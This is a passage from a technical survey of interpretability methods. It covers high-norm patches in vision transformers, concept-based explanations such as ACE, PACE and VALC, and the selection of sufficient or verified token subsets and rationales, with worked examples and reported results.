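The original study treated bright spots and high norms as the same thing. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated its experiments in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* They confirmed the main results for the largest DINOv2 model, but several claims didn't hold for other models. Some small versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III also had high-norm patches, so size isn't the only cause. In DINOv2-L, the second-largest DINOv2 model they tested, some bright spots on the attention map didn't have high norms.

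Two networks that process pictures at several scales or in local windows behaved differently from the others. In one, PVT, the high-norm patches predicted the class less well than ordinary patches (63.5% against 69.3%). Baxevanakis and colleagues conclude that the cause of the outliers is still unknown.

Their results also bear on a study that disagrees, *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026). It found that features of high-norm patches mostly described texture and background, and that removing the most active features changed the model's output vectors by only 0.31%. But the study used the small DINOv2 model, which has no clear outliers, and took the 2.37% of patches with the highest norms, so its result probably describes fairly ordinary patches.

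Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that high norms are a symptom. They compare models using a Patch Score, the cosine similarity between a patch's final vector $x_p$ and the summary vector $q$ of the whole picture:

$$S_p = \frac{x_p \cdot q}{\lVert x_p\rVert\,\lVert q\rVert}.$$

Dividing by the norms prevents a patch from scoring high merely because its vector is long. A second measure, Point-in-Box, is the share of pictures in which the highest-scoring patch lies inside the box annotators drew around the object.

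| Training | Network | High-norm patches? | Point-in-Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | ResNet | no | 68.4% |
| Labels | Transformer | yes | 42.7% |
| Labels | Transformer with registers | no | 41.5% |
| Pictures alone (DINO) | ResNet | no | 71.1% |
| Pictures alone (DINO) | Transformer | no | 45.3% |
| Captions (OpenCLIP) | ResNet | no | 53.9% |
| Captions (OpenCLIP) | Transformer | yes | 39.8% |
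| Captions (OpenCLIP) | Transformer with registers | no | 37.6% |

Registers removed the high norms but didn't raise Point-in-Box, and DINO's transformer scored low despite having no high norms. High norms therefore can't be the reason the highest Patch Scores fall on the background.

The size of the gap between transformers and ResNets is harder to interpret. A ResNet has no CLS token, so Shi and colleagues use the average of its patch vectors as the summary. Patches with strong responses contribute more to that average, so they tend to be similar to it for that reason alone.

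Shi and colleagues call their explanation lazy aggregation. Each training label applies to the whole picture and doesn't mark where the object is, and attention lets information travel between any two patches. The network can therefore spread information about the object into the many background patches without penalty. When the researchers restricted attention in every layer of a small transformer to local windows, Point-in-Box rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, but accuracy dropped from 72.3% to 63.9%. Larger patches, which reduce the share of background tokens, had similar effects on both measures.

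LaSt-ViT addresses this by changing how the network builds its summary vector. For each number in the vector, it averages only the patches whose values are most stable under a smoothing filter. Point-in-Box rose from 42.7% to 55.1% for the transformer trained on labels, and the high norms disappeared.

Shi and colleagues ranked the patches by Patch Score, which measures their similarity to the summary, then masked some of them in the input picture and ran an ImageNet classifier again. Masking the top-scoring half barely changed its accuracy, and masking some high-scoring patches even raised it by as much as 1.2%. Masking the 70% of patches with the lowest scores reduced accuracy by up to 60%. Selecting the patches most similar to the summary would therefore have been close to the opposite of selecting the ones the classifier needed.

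The masking test suggests that the classifier doesn't rely on the sky to recognise birds, since it can do without those patches in the picture. Shi and colleagues call the background patches shortcuts, which could suggest that the model relies on scenery, but that is a separate problem. The test doesn't show that the model can do without the information stored at those positions. Even with the sky masked, the network can still compute a vector there or store the information elsewhere.

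### How the information gets there

Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, propose a more specific explanation, that patches copy information from the CLS token. Using 100 photographs, they tracked background patches through the layers of DINOv2-L, choosing those that received more attention from the CLS token than any object patch did. These patches first attended heavily to the CLS token, which received a peak of 40% of their attention in layer 15. Their norms rose sharply around layer 17, and the CLS token began to attend heavily to them around layers 18 to 20.

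The order of events doesn't prove that one caused the next, so Ma and colleagues limited how much any patch could attend to the CLS token. Tighter limits produced smaller norms. When they blocked this attention completely, the average norm of the unusual patches fell from 523 to 124, and the share of the CLS token's attention that went to them fell from 28.6% to 11.5%. Copying from the CLS token is therefore a major cause in this model, but not the only one, because the norm of these patches was still about two and a half times that of other background patches. The neurons that Jiang and colleagues found may account for some of the rest.

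This account would also explain high Patch Scores in the background, because a patch that copies from the CLS token tends to resemble it, whatever the patch originally showed.

Ma and colleagues also noticed that norms in DINOv2-L fall sharply in the final block, so they measured them one block earlier. Baxevanakis and colleagues used the final block, which may be why they found bright spots without high norms in this model. If so, the two findings don't conflict, and a search for outliers should cover more than the final block.

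### Selecting at the input or at a late layer

A patch of water can matter inside the network even when the water in the photograph is unimportant. Suppose a two-layer classifier scores 1 if it detects a beak and 0 otherwise. In the first layer, the water patch attends only to the beak patch, and a feed-forward step erases the water patch's original content. The beak patch and the CLS token each attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the CLS token attends only to the water patch, and the classifier computes its score from the result.

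| Method | Beak patch | Water patch |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the patch in the photograph | 1 | 0 |
| Erase the patch's vector between the layers | 0 | 1 |
| Last-layer attention | 0 | 1 |
| Rollout | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first two rows give opposite rankings, and both are correct. The prediction depends on the beak in the photograph, but after the first layer the information about the beak is at the water's position. Rollout gives a tie because it assumes that half of the water patch's own content survives and leaves out the feed-forward step that erased that content.

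Where to select tokens depends on what the selection is for. Someone cropping a photograph to the part that matters should select at the input, because cropping to the brightest patch on the attention map would leave only water. An engineer who deletes tokens halfway through the network to save computation should select at that layer. Deleting the water patch there would destroy the prediction, even though the classifier would have done just as well if the original photograph had contained no water.

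## How do explanations built on topics and concepts choose tokens?

Software can't count patches across photographs directly, but it can group patches that look alike, such as duck bills in different photographs, and treat each group as one item, called a concept. It can then count concepts across a class, much as it counts words and codebook tokens. Counting concepts has the same problem as topic models, because patches of sky form a group as easily as bills do.

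### Grouping first, scoring afterwards

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, proposed a method called ACE that explains a whole class of an image classifier:

1. Take 50 pictures of the class and cut each one up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to get pieces that range from textures to whole objects.
2. Resize each segment, run it through the classifier by itself, and record its embedding in a late layer.
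3. Sort the embeddings into 25 clusters and keep the 40 segments closest to each cluster's centre.
4. Discard rare clusters. A cluster stays if its segments come from more than half of the pictures, while one that covers fewer pictures needs more segments to stay.
5. Score each remaining cluster with TCAV, an earlier measure of importance. It is the share of the class's pictures for which the class score rises when the software nudges the picture's embedding slightly towards the concept.

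Only the fifth step uses the classifier's score for the class. The first four find whatever is common in the pictures. Asphalt, for example, appears in almost every picture of a police van, so it forms a cluster, but it was not important to the prediction of the network, Inception-V3. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Jerseys were also common, appearing in 48 of the 50 training pictures that Ghorbani and colleagues checked.

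Filtering by frequency before measuring importance can discard concepts that are rare but important. If a photographer's watermark appears in 5 of the 50 pictures and determines the prediction in all five, ACE would probably discard it in the fourth step. TCAV also doesn't account for the size of an effect. A concept that raises the score by 0.001 in 95% of pictures gets 0.95, while one that raises it by 0.4 in 60% gets 0.60.

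The rankings still did well when the researchers tested them on 1,000 new pictures from 100 classes. When they removed the five most important concepts, the network misclassified more than 80% of the pictures it had previously got right. They also pasted examples of a class's top four concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the classes, the network recognised more than 80% of these collages.

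### A concept can describe a picture without affecting the prediction

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that ACE and its successors all have the same two stages. The first stage compresses the embeddings. If each row of a matrix $A$ is the embedding of one picture, the software looks for a small set of concept vectors $V$ and amounts $U$ that minimise

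$$\lVert A - UV^{\mathsf T}\rVert^2.$$

ACE's clustering is the special case in which each embedding gets exactly one concept. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which Fel and colleagues prefer, can represent an embedding as a sum of several concepts with positive weights. Neither method's objective includes the prediction, so a grass concept may be needed to reconstruct the embedding of a St Bernard on a lawn even if the network doesn't need grass to recognise the dog.

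The second stage is attribution, with concepts in place of tokens. It is simplest in the layer just before the output, where the class score $y$ is a weighted sum of the embedding's values. If $w$ holds the weights, $b$ is a constant and the picture contains an amount $u_i$ of concept $v_i$, then

$$y \approx b + \sum_i u_i\,(v_i \cdot w).$$

Suppose grass has an amount of 5 and a $v\cdot w$ of 0.02, while the dog's face has an amount of 2 and a $v\cdot w$ of 1.5. Grass then contributes 0.1 to the score and the face contributes 3, although grass is the larger part of the description. Because the contributions add up, Fel and colleagues could prove that several methods, including occlusion and integrated gradients, rank the concepts in this layer as well as possible on three tests that remove or add concepts. The proof covers removing a concept from the embedding, not hiding patches in the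 photograph.

They also divide a concept's importance for a class into two parts. Prevalence is how often the concept is the most important one in a picture, and reliability is the network's accuracy on those pictures. For lemons, the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of pictures. A pile of round, yellow objects was much less reliable, since the network was right in only 40% of the pictures where it was the most important concept. A concept can appear often and still have low prevalence. Grass, for example, could appear in every picture of a St Bernard and have a prevalence of 0 if it was never the most important concept.

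### PACE

Wang, Tan and Wang (2024), in *Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers*, adapt LDA to the patches of an image transformer. Patches have no vocabulary, so in their method, PACE, each topic becomes a concept, which is a Gaussian distribution over embeddings, with a mean $\mu_k$ and a covariance $\Sigma_k$. PACE treats each picture as if this recipe had produced it:

1. Draw a mixture $\theta$ of the $K$ concepts from a Dirichlet distribution.
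2. For each patch $j$, draw one concept from that mixture.
3. Draw the patch's embedding $e_j$ from that concept's Gaussian, and count it $J a_j$ times.

Here $J$ is the number of patches and $a_j$ is the CLS token's average attention to patch $j$ in the last layer. A patch with 20% of the attention in a picture of 197 patches counts as 39.4 patches. (The figure of 197 presumably includes the CLS token.) These fractional counts determine where a concept's centre lies:

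$$\mu_k = \frac{\sum_{m,j}\phi_{mjk}\,a_{mj}\,e_{mj}}{\sum_{m,j}\phi_{mjk}\,a_{mj}},$$

where $\phi_{mjk}$ is the estimated probability that patch $j$ of picture $m$ belongs to concept $k$. The mean is a weighted average, so patches with more attention pull it harder.

The recipe so far only describes embeddings. PACE adds two terms and maximises the sum $L_e + L_f + L_s$. The embedding term $L_e$ is high when the Gaussians fit the patches, weighted by attention. The label term $L_f$ is high when the picture's average concept membership $\bar\phi$ predicts the label $\hat y$ that the transformer chose:

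$$L_f \approx \eta_{\hat y}\cdot\bar\phi - \log\sum_n e^{\eta_n\cdot\bar\phi}.$$

Each class $n$ has a learned vector $\eta_n$ with one weight per concept. The stability term $L_s$ is high when a picture's concepts match those of an altered copy, such as a crop, better than they match those of other pictures.

PACE then explains the dataset with the Gaussians, a picture with $\theta$, and a patch with $\phi$. To select patches, a user could pick the strongest concept in $\theta$ and take the patches most likely to belong to it. But $\phi$ measures membership in concepts, and each patch's values add up to 1. A patch that is certainly sky therefore gets a value of 1 for the sky concept whether or not the transformer uses that patch.

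Wang and colleagues tested PACE with 100 concepts on ViT-Base, a mid-sized image transformer. They used three standard datasets, which cover 102 kinds of flower, 196 car models and 200 bird species, as well as 2,000 artificial pictures of coloured shapes on black. They measured faithfulness as the accuracy of a logistic regression trained to predict the transformer's label from $\theta$. Stability is the relative change in $\theta$ when the picture is altered, and sparsity is the share of concepts with values near zero.

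| Method | Faithfulness: colours | Flowers | Cars | Birds | Average change (lower is better) | Average sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 2.02 | 0.23 |
| LIME | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.57 | 0.55 |
| Saliency (plain gradients) | **1.00** | 0.57 | **0.50** | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| AGI (integrated adversarial gradients) | **1.00** | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 1.74 | 0.04 |
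| CRAFT (matrix factorisation) | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.85 | 0.23 |
| PACE | **1.00** | **0.80** | **0.50** | **0.56** | **0.11** | **0.64** |

PACE was clearly ahead on flowers and tied with plain gradients on colours and cars. Its advantage in stability is much larger, but its objective rewards stability directly. CRAFT's near-zero scores may be weak evidence about its concepts. It learns a separate set for each class, so its first concept for one bird class is unrelated to its first for another, and a single regression over all classes can't use the resulting numbers.

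Another problem with the faithfulness scores is that PACE uses the transformer's label as an input when it infers the concepts of a new picture, and the regression then has to recover that same label. A method that stored the label in a spare concept would score 1.00 without explaining anything. PACE doesn't go nearly that far, since the regression couldn't recover half of the car labels, but the comparison still favours it somewhat.

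The regression tests whether concepts predict the label, but masking is needed to test whether the transformer needs the patches. If every albatross in the collection flies over the sea, a sea concept will predict "albatross" well even if the transformer ignores water.

### VALC

The same three researchers and two colleagues built a counterpart for text, VALC, which Wang, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Language Concepts for Interpreting Foundation Language Models*, applied to BERT. It uses Gaussian concepts and a Dirichlet mixture for each document, like PACE, but has no label term or stability term. Each word has a count $w_j$, which VALC can set in three ways. The simplest gives every word a count of 1. The second multiplies the word's attention by a fixed length, and the third rescales attention so that the counts add up to the document's true length $J_m$:

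$$w_{mj} = \frac{J_m\,a_{mj}}{\sum_i a_{mi}}.$$

The rescaling is necessary because some attention goes to the padding that fills up short texts. Suppose the words of "great film, superb cast" get attention of 0.20, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.05, and padding gets the rest. Rescaling gives the words counts of 1.6, 0.4, 1.6 and 0.4. VALC also uses embeddings that depend on context, so the same word can belong to different concepts in different documents.

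In the main test, concept editing, Wang and colleagues froze BERT, trained a classifier on its CLS embeddings, subtracted one concept from each document's embedding and measured accuracy again. They compared VALC with SHAP and LIME, which gave identical results here, and with BERTopic and CETopic, which cluster BERT's document embeddings and pick words for each cluster. They also repeated the logistic regression test.

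| | Editing: 20 Newsgroups | M10 | BBC News | Regression: 20 Newsgroups | M10 | BBC News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 51.3% | 69.7% | 93.7% | – | – | – |
| SHAP or LIME | 61.7% | 75.6% | 96.0% | 5.8% | 13.9% | 22.9% |
| BERTopic | 60.8% | 76.8% | 95.5% | 17.2% | 87.6% | 64.6% |
| CETopic | 61.9% | 79.2% | **96.9%** | 79.2% | 96.4% | **100%** |
| VALC | **62.5%** | **80.7%** | 96.4% | **89.8%** | **99.5%** | **100%** |

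VALC achieves its large gains from editing by using the document's correct label to choose which concept to subtract. It tries each of the 100 concepts and keeps the edit that moves the classifier most towards the right answer. If each edit independently had a 1% chance of correcting a particular mistake, at least one of the 100 would correct it 63% of the time. Subtracting a random concept left accuracy almost unchanged, at 51.1% on 20 Newsgroups. The size of the edit also matters, since accuracy on that collection was only 54.6% before the researchers tuned that size. The test shows that subtracting a concept can change BERT's answers, but not that the concept caused the original mistake.

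The regression results are easier to interpret than PACE's because VALC never receives the label. They show that the concepts preserve most of the information that separates the classes, but they don't support the explanations of single words. For instance, BERT classified a document on petroleum chemistry as agriculture, and VALC attributed the error to the word "air", which belonged to a farming concept. Deleting "air" and running BERT again would have tested this explanation directly.

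### Does attention keep background out?

PACE and VALC both rely on attention to give unimportant tokens small counts. Wang and colleagues report in the VALC paper that BERT gives much less attention to stopwords, so VALC doesn't need to delete them first. They also prove that attention-based counts fit the remaining words at least as well as equal counts do. But the proof assumes that every stopword gets no more than an equal share of the weight and every other word gets no less, and only experiments can show whether BERT's attention meets that condition. The experiments may also have contained few stopwords, since the vocabularies had only 1,612 to 2,949 words.

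In images, attention often goes to patches outside the object, which would then get higher counts. Suppose a bird picture has 100 patches of sky and four of beak. If each beak patch gets 10% of the attention and each sky patch 0.2%, beak has twice the total count of sky. If three sky patches get 15% each instead, sky's total rises to about 64%, and PACE has to fit sky well to raise its embedding term. This is an inference from the formulas, and neither paper tests it.

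Attention artefacts could also make a concept's example patches misleading. PACE illustrates a concept with the patches whose embeddings lie closest to its centre. If some sky patches store information about the bird's species, as they do in certain large transformers, a concept made up of those patches could predict the species very well even though all its examples show only sky. Again, nobody has checked this for PACE.

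The label term helps PACE avoid concepts based on content common to all classes, because such content doesn't help to predict a label. In the artificial pictures, which all had a black background, PACE's top four concepts were the four colours. But the label term has limited influence on the patches with the most attention. When PACE assigns a patch to a concept, it multiplies the fit of the patch's embedding by the patch's attention, and the label part by $1/J$. If a patch has ten times the average attention, the fit of its embedding therefore counts ten times as much, relative to the label, as for an average patch.

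The label term can't exclude the reeds from the earlier bird example, which are outside the object but typical of the class, and it may even favour them. In the bird collection, the top three concepts for the black-footed albatross were ocean, brown feathers and long wings. The top three included rocks or moss for the crested auklet, and grass or branches for the rusty blackbird. Wang and colleagues describe these habitats as crucial for the classification, which could be true, but they didn't test this by removing the ocean.

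### Readable explanations favour common concepts

Trying to make an explanation readable can also lead to a preference for large, frequent concepts. In *UFO*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied this with concepts such as "bed" and "pillow" that people had already labelled in a collection of photographs. Their method picks 16 or 32 concepts and combines them to imitate a network that recognises scenes. It has three levels of understandability. At the highest, each concept is marked present or absent according to the human labels. At the middle level, each concept is represented by a probability, and at the lowest by any number. The method can imitate either the network's full output or only its chosen class.

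The most understandable explanations generally used concepts that occurred in more pictures, filled more of each picture and were easier for the network to learn. When the method imitated the full output for "downtown", the top three concepts were building, wall and sky at the highest level of understandability, and baby buggy, flag and ladder at the lowest. Explanations at the middle level also used more frequent and larger concepts than those at the lowest, but not consistently when the method imitated only the chosen class.

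Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute the effect of frequency to how much information a yes-or-no label can carry. The label carries about 0.08 bits per picture for a concept present in 1% of pictures, about 0.88 bits for one present in 30%, and none for one present in every picture. Using only yes-or-no labels therefore favours content that is common but not universal, such as the reeds.

The more understandable explanations also imitated the network less closely. The network's full output covers 365 scene types, of which the researchers examined 20. With the full output, the explanations' average distance from the network's output was 4.12 at the highest level of understandability and 2.20 at the lowest. Changing the settings usually replaced nearly the whole explanation, and two versions typically shared only one of the ten most important concepts for a scene type. "Understandability" here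 is a mathematical setting, and the study didn't test whether people understood the explanations better.

### Training concepts to affect the output

Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, make importance a criterion in the search for concepts. They found that existing methods often produced concepts that correlated with a language model's predictions, but that removing these concepts hardly changed the predictions. On news articles, one such method, ConceptSHAP, produced a concept whose keywords included "one", "two", "new" and "first".

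HI-Concept translates a language model's internal activity into ten concepts and trains a small network, the decoder, to reconstruct the activity from them. The training rewards both accurate reconstruction and the concepts' impact, which is the average change in the predicted probabilities when a concept is set to zero. One of the concepts for BERT had keywords such as "NBA", "football", "league" and "coach".

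HI-Concept's concepts had more impact than those of four other methods in five of six combinations of model and dataset. For BERT on film reviews, their average impact was 0.104, compared with 0.050 for ConceptSHAP and 0.057 for the best alternative. The exception was a small transformer trained from scratch on news, where one alternative scored 0.049 and HI-Concept 0.045. For BERT on news, adding the reward for impact doubled the impact from 0.029 to 0.058, and the reconstruction still reproduced 99.9% of BERT's predictions.

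Zhao and colleagues also had four people read 100 news articles and mark up to three words in each that they thought had caused the prediction. HI-Concept gave these words an average score of 0.83, compared with 0.41 for ConceptSHAP. Because the annotators judged from the text, this result supports plausibility more than faithfulness.

HI-Concept's impact scores are weaker evidence than a test on the original text would be. The method removes a concept from the decoder's input, and training adjusts both the decoder and the concepts to increase the effect of that removal. The decoder could learn to produce very different activity whenever a concept is missing, even if deleting the corresponding words would barely affect BERT. Accurate reconstruction with all ten concepts present doesn't rule this out. Deleting "NBA" and "coach" from an article and running BERT again would test the effect of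 those words without involving the decoder.

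## Can a set of tokens be chosen without ranking them one by one?

Deleting "NBA" and "coach" together would test them as a set. Attribution methods rank tokens first and then take the top ones as the set, so they can select both halves of the bird's beak and leave out the reeds. Other methods choose the set directly, either by searching for a small group of tokens that is enough for the prediction or by training a second network to pick the tokens.

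### Hiding tokens until the prediction fails

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, search for sufficient input subsets. Such a subset $S$ is a minimal set of tokens for which

$$f(x_S) \ge \tau.$$

The user chooses the threshold $\tau$, and $x_S$ is the input with average values in place of every token outside $S$. The search has three steps:

1. Start with all tokens visible. Try hiding each one, and hide the token whose absence lowers the score least. Repeat until nothing is visible.
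2. Restore the tokens in reverse order, starting with the last one hidden, until the score reaches $\tau$. The restored tokens are the first subset.
3. Hide that subset permanently and repeat the first two steps on the rest, until the remaining tokens can't reach $\tau$ together.

The earlier bird classifier's score is $0.7\min(1, b_1+b_2)+0.3r$, where $b_1$ and $b_2$ stand for the two halves of the beak and $r$ for the reeds. The first step, with grey as the filler, is as follows.

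| Visible patches | Score without left half | Score without right half | Score without reeds | Patch to hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | Left half (tied with right) |
| Right half and reeds | – | 0.3 | 0.7 | Reeds |
| Right half | – | 0 | – | Right half |

Suppose the threshold is 0.9. Restoring the right half of the beak gives 0.7, which is too low. Adding the reeds gives 1.0, so the right half and the reeds form the first subset. Only the left half remains, and it scores 0.7 alone, so the search ends.

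With a threshold of 0.6, the same search returns two subsets, the right half alone and the left half alone, so the explanation omits the reeds. With the higher threshold, the search leaves out the pair made up of the left half and the reeds. This pair would also reach 0.9, but the subsets the search returns can't share a token.

Elimination takes many more runs than occlusion. A picture with 196 patches needs 19,306 runs for the first subset, though a graphics card can process all the candidates for one removal together. Stopping as soon as the score falls below the threshold would save time, but the score can recover as more tokens are removed, much as the prediction of Kelly and Chockler's network changed from "ladybug" to a newt and back.

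The method guarantees that no single token in a subset is dispensable, but the subset may not be the smallest possible. For example, a classifier might score 1 if it finds both "not" and "bad", 0.9 if it finds only "superb", and 0 otherwise. For "superb cast, not bad" and a threshold of 0.8, elimination hides "superb" early because the score stays at 1. The first subset is "not bad", although "superb" alone would have been enough. Tokens that the model ignores never get into a subset, but in image classifiers, small sufficient subsets can consist of border pixels that mean nothing to a person.

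Carter and colleagues tested the method on a recurrent network that rates the aroma of beers from written reviews. When LIME and integrated gradients selected the same number of words as elimination, their selections often failed to reach the threshold, partly because only elimination optimises for this test. More tellingly, subsets from one network usually weren't sufficient for a second network with similar accuracy, so the subsets reflect the particular model, as a faithful explanation should. Sentences that people had marked as describing the aroma also often failed to preserve the prediction.

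### Rules that hold for many fillers

A sufficient input subset is sufficient with one particular filler. An anchor is a rule that has to hold for many. For example, "if the review contains 'not' and 'bad', the model answers positive" is an anchor if the model gives that answer for at least 95% of random variations that keep both words. If $h$ is the predicted label and $D(\cdot \mid S)$ generates variations that keep the tokens in $S$, the condition is

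$$P_{z\sim D(\cdot\mid S)}\bigl[h(z)=h(x)\bigr] \ge \tau.$$

The usual search starts with an empty rule and adds tokens, testing each candidate rule on sampled variations of the input. Among the rules that pass, it gives priority to those that apply to many inputs.

Suppose the bird classifier answers "bird" whenever its score is at least 0.6, and each variation shows each free patch with a probability of one half. Keeping the left half of the beak preserves the answer every time. The empty rule, which keeps nothing, preserves it 75% of the time, because at least one half of the beak is visible in three out of four variations. Keeping the reeds also preserves it 75% of the time, which is no better than keeping nothing. An anchor's percentage is therefore informative only when compared with the empty rule's.

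Sampling can also miss rare failures. If a rule fails once in 1,000 variations, a sample of 100 will show no failure about 90% of the time. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, therefore require a set that preserves the label for every allowed filler:

$$\arg\max_j f(x_S;\tilde x_{\bar S})_j = \arg\max_j f(x)_j \quad\text{for all } \tilde x \text{ with } \lVert \tilde x - x\rVert_p \le \epsilon.$$

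The tokens in $S$ keep their values, and the others can change in any way that stays within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original. A program called a verifier tries to prove that no such change can alter the label. For the bird classifier, if the left half of the beak is fully visible, the first term is 0.7 whatever happens to the right half, and the reeds add between 0 and 0.3. The score therefore stays between 0.7 and 1, so the label is always "bird".

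The value of $\epsilon$ affects what the guarantee means. If no patch can fade by more than 0.1, the lowest possible score is 0.97, and the empty set is provably sufficient. Leaving the reeds out of such an explanation doesn't show what would happen if they were covered with grey. If $\epsilon$ is very large, the allowed fillers include pictures with a second animal painted into the free area, and a sufficient set may have to contain most of the photograph.

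### The cost of a guarantee

To find a minimal set, the standard algorithm starts with all the tokens and tries removing each one in turn, using the verifier to check whether the rest are still sufficient. This takes one query per token, and each query is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. The result is minimal in that no token can be removed, but a different, smaller set may also be sufficient, as with "not bad".

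*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) distinguishes sets that can't lose a token from sets of the smallest possible size. An additive network, which computes a separate contribution for each token and adds them up, can illustrate the difference. Suppose its score is 1.1 above the point where the label changes, and freeing each of five tokens can lower the score by at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Freeing the first three can lower the score by at most 0.6, so the explanation needs only the other two. But if the algorithm frees the 0.9 token first and then the 0.1 token, freeing any other token could change the label, so it has to keep the remaining three.

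For additive networks, sorting the tokens by their largest possible effect gives the smallest set, so the number of verifier queries needed grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. For general networks, finding the smallest sufficient set is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete. In the worst case, it takes exponentially many queries, each of which is itself hard. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) proved in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that the same is true of a network that adds up separate components, even if each component combines only a small, fixed number of tokens.

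Their remedy is to limit how much the components overlap or to require a stricter kind of sufficiency. Suppose two components share a token. The first contributes −2 if the token is absent and 3 if it is present, while the second contributes 3 if it is absent and −2 if it is present. The sum is 1 either way, so letting the token vary can't change a positive label. The stricter definition lets the token be absent for one component and present for the other. The sum could then be −4, which would make the label negative, so the explanation has to include the token. The resulting set may be larger than necessary, but the verifier can analyse each component separately. On nine benchmarks, this approach produced much smaller explanations than the standard algorithm, and its models were more accurate than purely additive ones.

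These savings come from the network's design. For ordinary networks, Bassan and colleagues merge neurons that behave similarly and track the error this causes. The smaller network outputs a range that always contains the original's output, so any set of tokens that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. A set that fails on the smaller network may still be sufficient for the original, so the software tries again with a slightly larger network. Bassan and colleagues report smaller explanations in less time than with earlier verification methods, and found that sets from faster, unverified methods were mostly not sufficient under their definition. They still consider scaling a major challenge, so these guarantees are hard to obtain for a large transformer.

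### Training a network to select

Searching anew for each input is slow. A rationale model instead trains two networks together. The selector reads the whole text and produces a mask $s$ with a 1 for each word to keep and a 0 for each word to hide. The predictor sees only the kept words and predicts the label. Training maximises

$$\mathbb E\bigl[\log q(y \mid x\odot s) - \lambda R(s)\bigr],$$

where $q$ is the predictor's probability for the label $y$, $x\odot s$ is the masked text, and $R(s)$ usually counts the kept words. Some versions add a penalty for breaks between them, so that the selection reads as phrases.

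Learning to explain, or L2X, uses almost the same objective to explain an existing model. The label $y$ is then the existing model's answer, and a fixed limit of $k$ tokens replaces the penalty. The objective comes from mutual information, which measures how much the kept tokens $x_S$ reveal about the answer:

$$I(x_S; y) \ge H(y) + \mathbb E[\log q(y\mid x_S)].$$

The uncertainty $H(y)$ doesn't depend on the selection, so training a better predictor and selector raises a lower bound on the mutual information. Once trained, the selector explains a new input in a single pass.

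Training is awkward because the mask contains only zeros and ones. A slight change to the selector usually leaves the mask unchanged, so the prediction provides no gradient to follow. One solution, the policy gradient, samples masks and makes the more successful ones more probable. If $L$ is the loss and $b$ its recent average, the gradient is

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(L-b)\,\nabla\log p(s\mid x)\bigr].$$

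This works for any kind of mask, but the estimates are noisy. L2X uses a smooth approximation, known as the Concrete or Gumbel-Softmax distribution. If the selector gives token $i$ a probability $\pi_i$, the soft mask is

$$c_i = \frac{e^{(\log \pi_i+g_i)/T}}{\sum_j e^{(\log\pi_j+g_j)/T}},$$

where $g_i$ is random noise and $T$ is a temperature. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight goes to one token. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and no noise, the first token gets 0.6 at a temperature of 1 and 0.999 at 0.1. A "straight-through" version shows the predictor a hard mask but uses the soft mask's gradient to update the selector.

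The information bottleneck is a related objective. With $z$ for the masked input, training maximises

$$I(z;y) - \beta\, I(z;x).$$

The first term rewards information about the label, and the second penalises information about the input. The second term is hard to calculate, so a common substitute is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selector's probability of keeping each token and a fixed probability such as 0.2. With 0.2, the divergence is 1.61 for a token that is certain to be kept and 0.22 for one that is certain to be hidden. A token is therefore worth keeping only if it raises the log-probability of the prediction by at least $1.39\beta$. Yang and colleagues apply the bottleneck principle to the classifier behind their explanations of image generators.

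### Selecting several pieces of text

A single selection of tokens can mix different reasons for a prediction. *EDUCE* (Bouchacourt and Denoyer, 2019) presents a text classifier that separates these reasons into concepts. For each of ten concepts, the model picks an excerpt of three to ten words and determines from it whether the concept is present. It then predicts the label from the ten yes-or-no answers alone. A second classifier predicts which concept each excerpt belongs to, which encourages excerpts for the same concept to resemble each other and differ from the rest. The model learns which excerpts to pick using the policy gradient, and learns the yes-or-no decisions using the straight-through method.

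On news articles in four categories, EDUCE was right 87.5% of the time, compared with 92.1% for a recurrent network that read the full text. Without the concept classifier, accuracy was slightly higher, at 88.2%, but the excerpts were much less consistent. A newly trained classifier matched only 31% of them to their concepts, compared with 78% for the full version. Making the concepts consistent therefore lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point here, while reducing each article to ten yes-or-no answers lowered it by about four.

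ConRAT, which Antognini and Faltings (2021), in *Rationalization through Concepts*, developed for reviews, shows its predictor the words themselves. It picks one passage of fixed length $\ell$ for each concept, decides which concepts are present, and adds up a weighted prediction from each. To discourage duplicates, training penalises overlap between the masks, which form the rows of a matrix $M$:

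$$\lVert MM^{\mathsf T}-\ell I\rVert_F^2.$$

Two identical ten-word passages get a penalty of 200, two passages that share three words get 18, and passages that don't overlap get none. A second penalty discourages passages with similar meanings.

Antognini and Faltings trained ConRAT on overall beer ratings, kept the five most distinct of its ten concepts, and matched them by hand to the aspects people rate, such as aroma and taste. With 20-word passages, ConRAT's average F1 score for agreement with human annotations was 44.9 out of 100. The best alternative scored 34.8, even though its developers could train it on separate ratings for each aspect. This is evidence that ConRAT's selections are plausible, though matching the concepts by hand may have helped it somewhat.

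### Signalling the label through the choice of token

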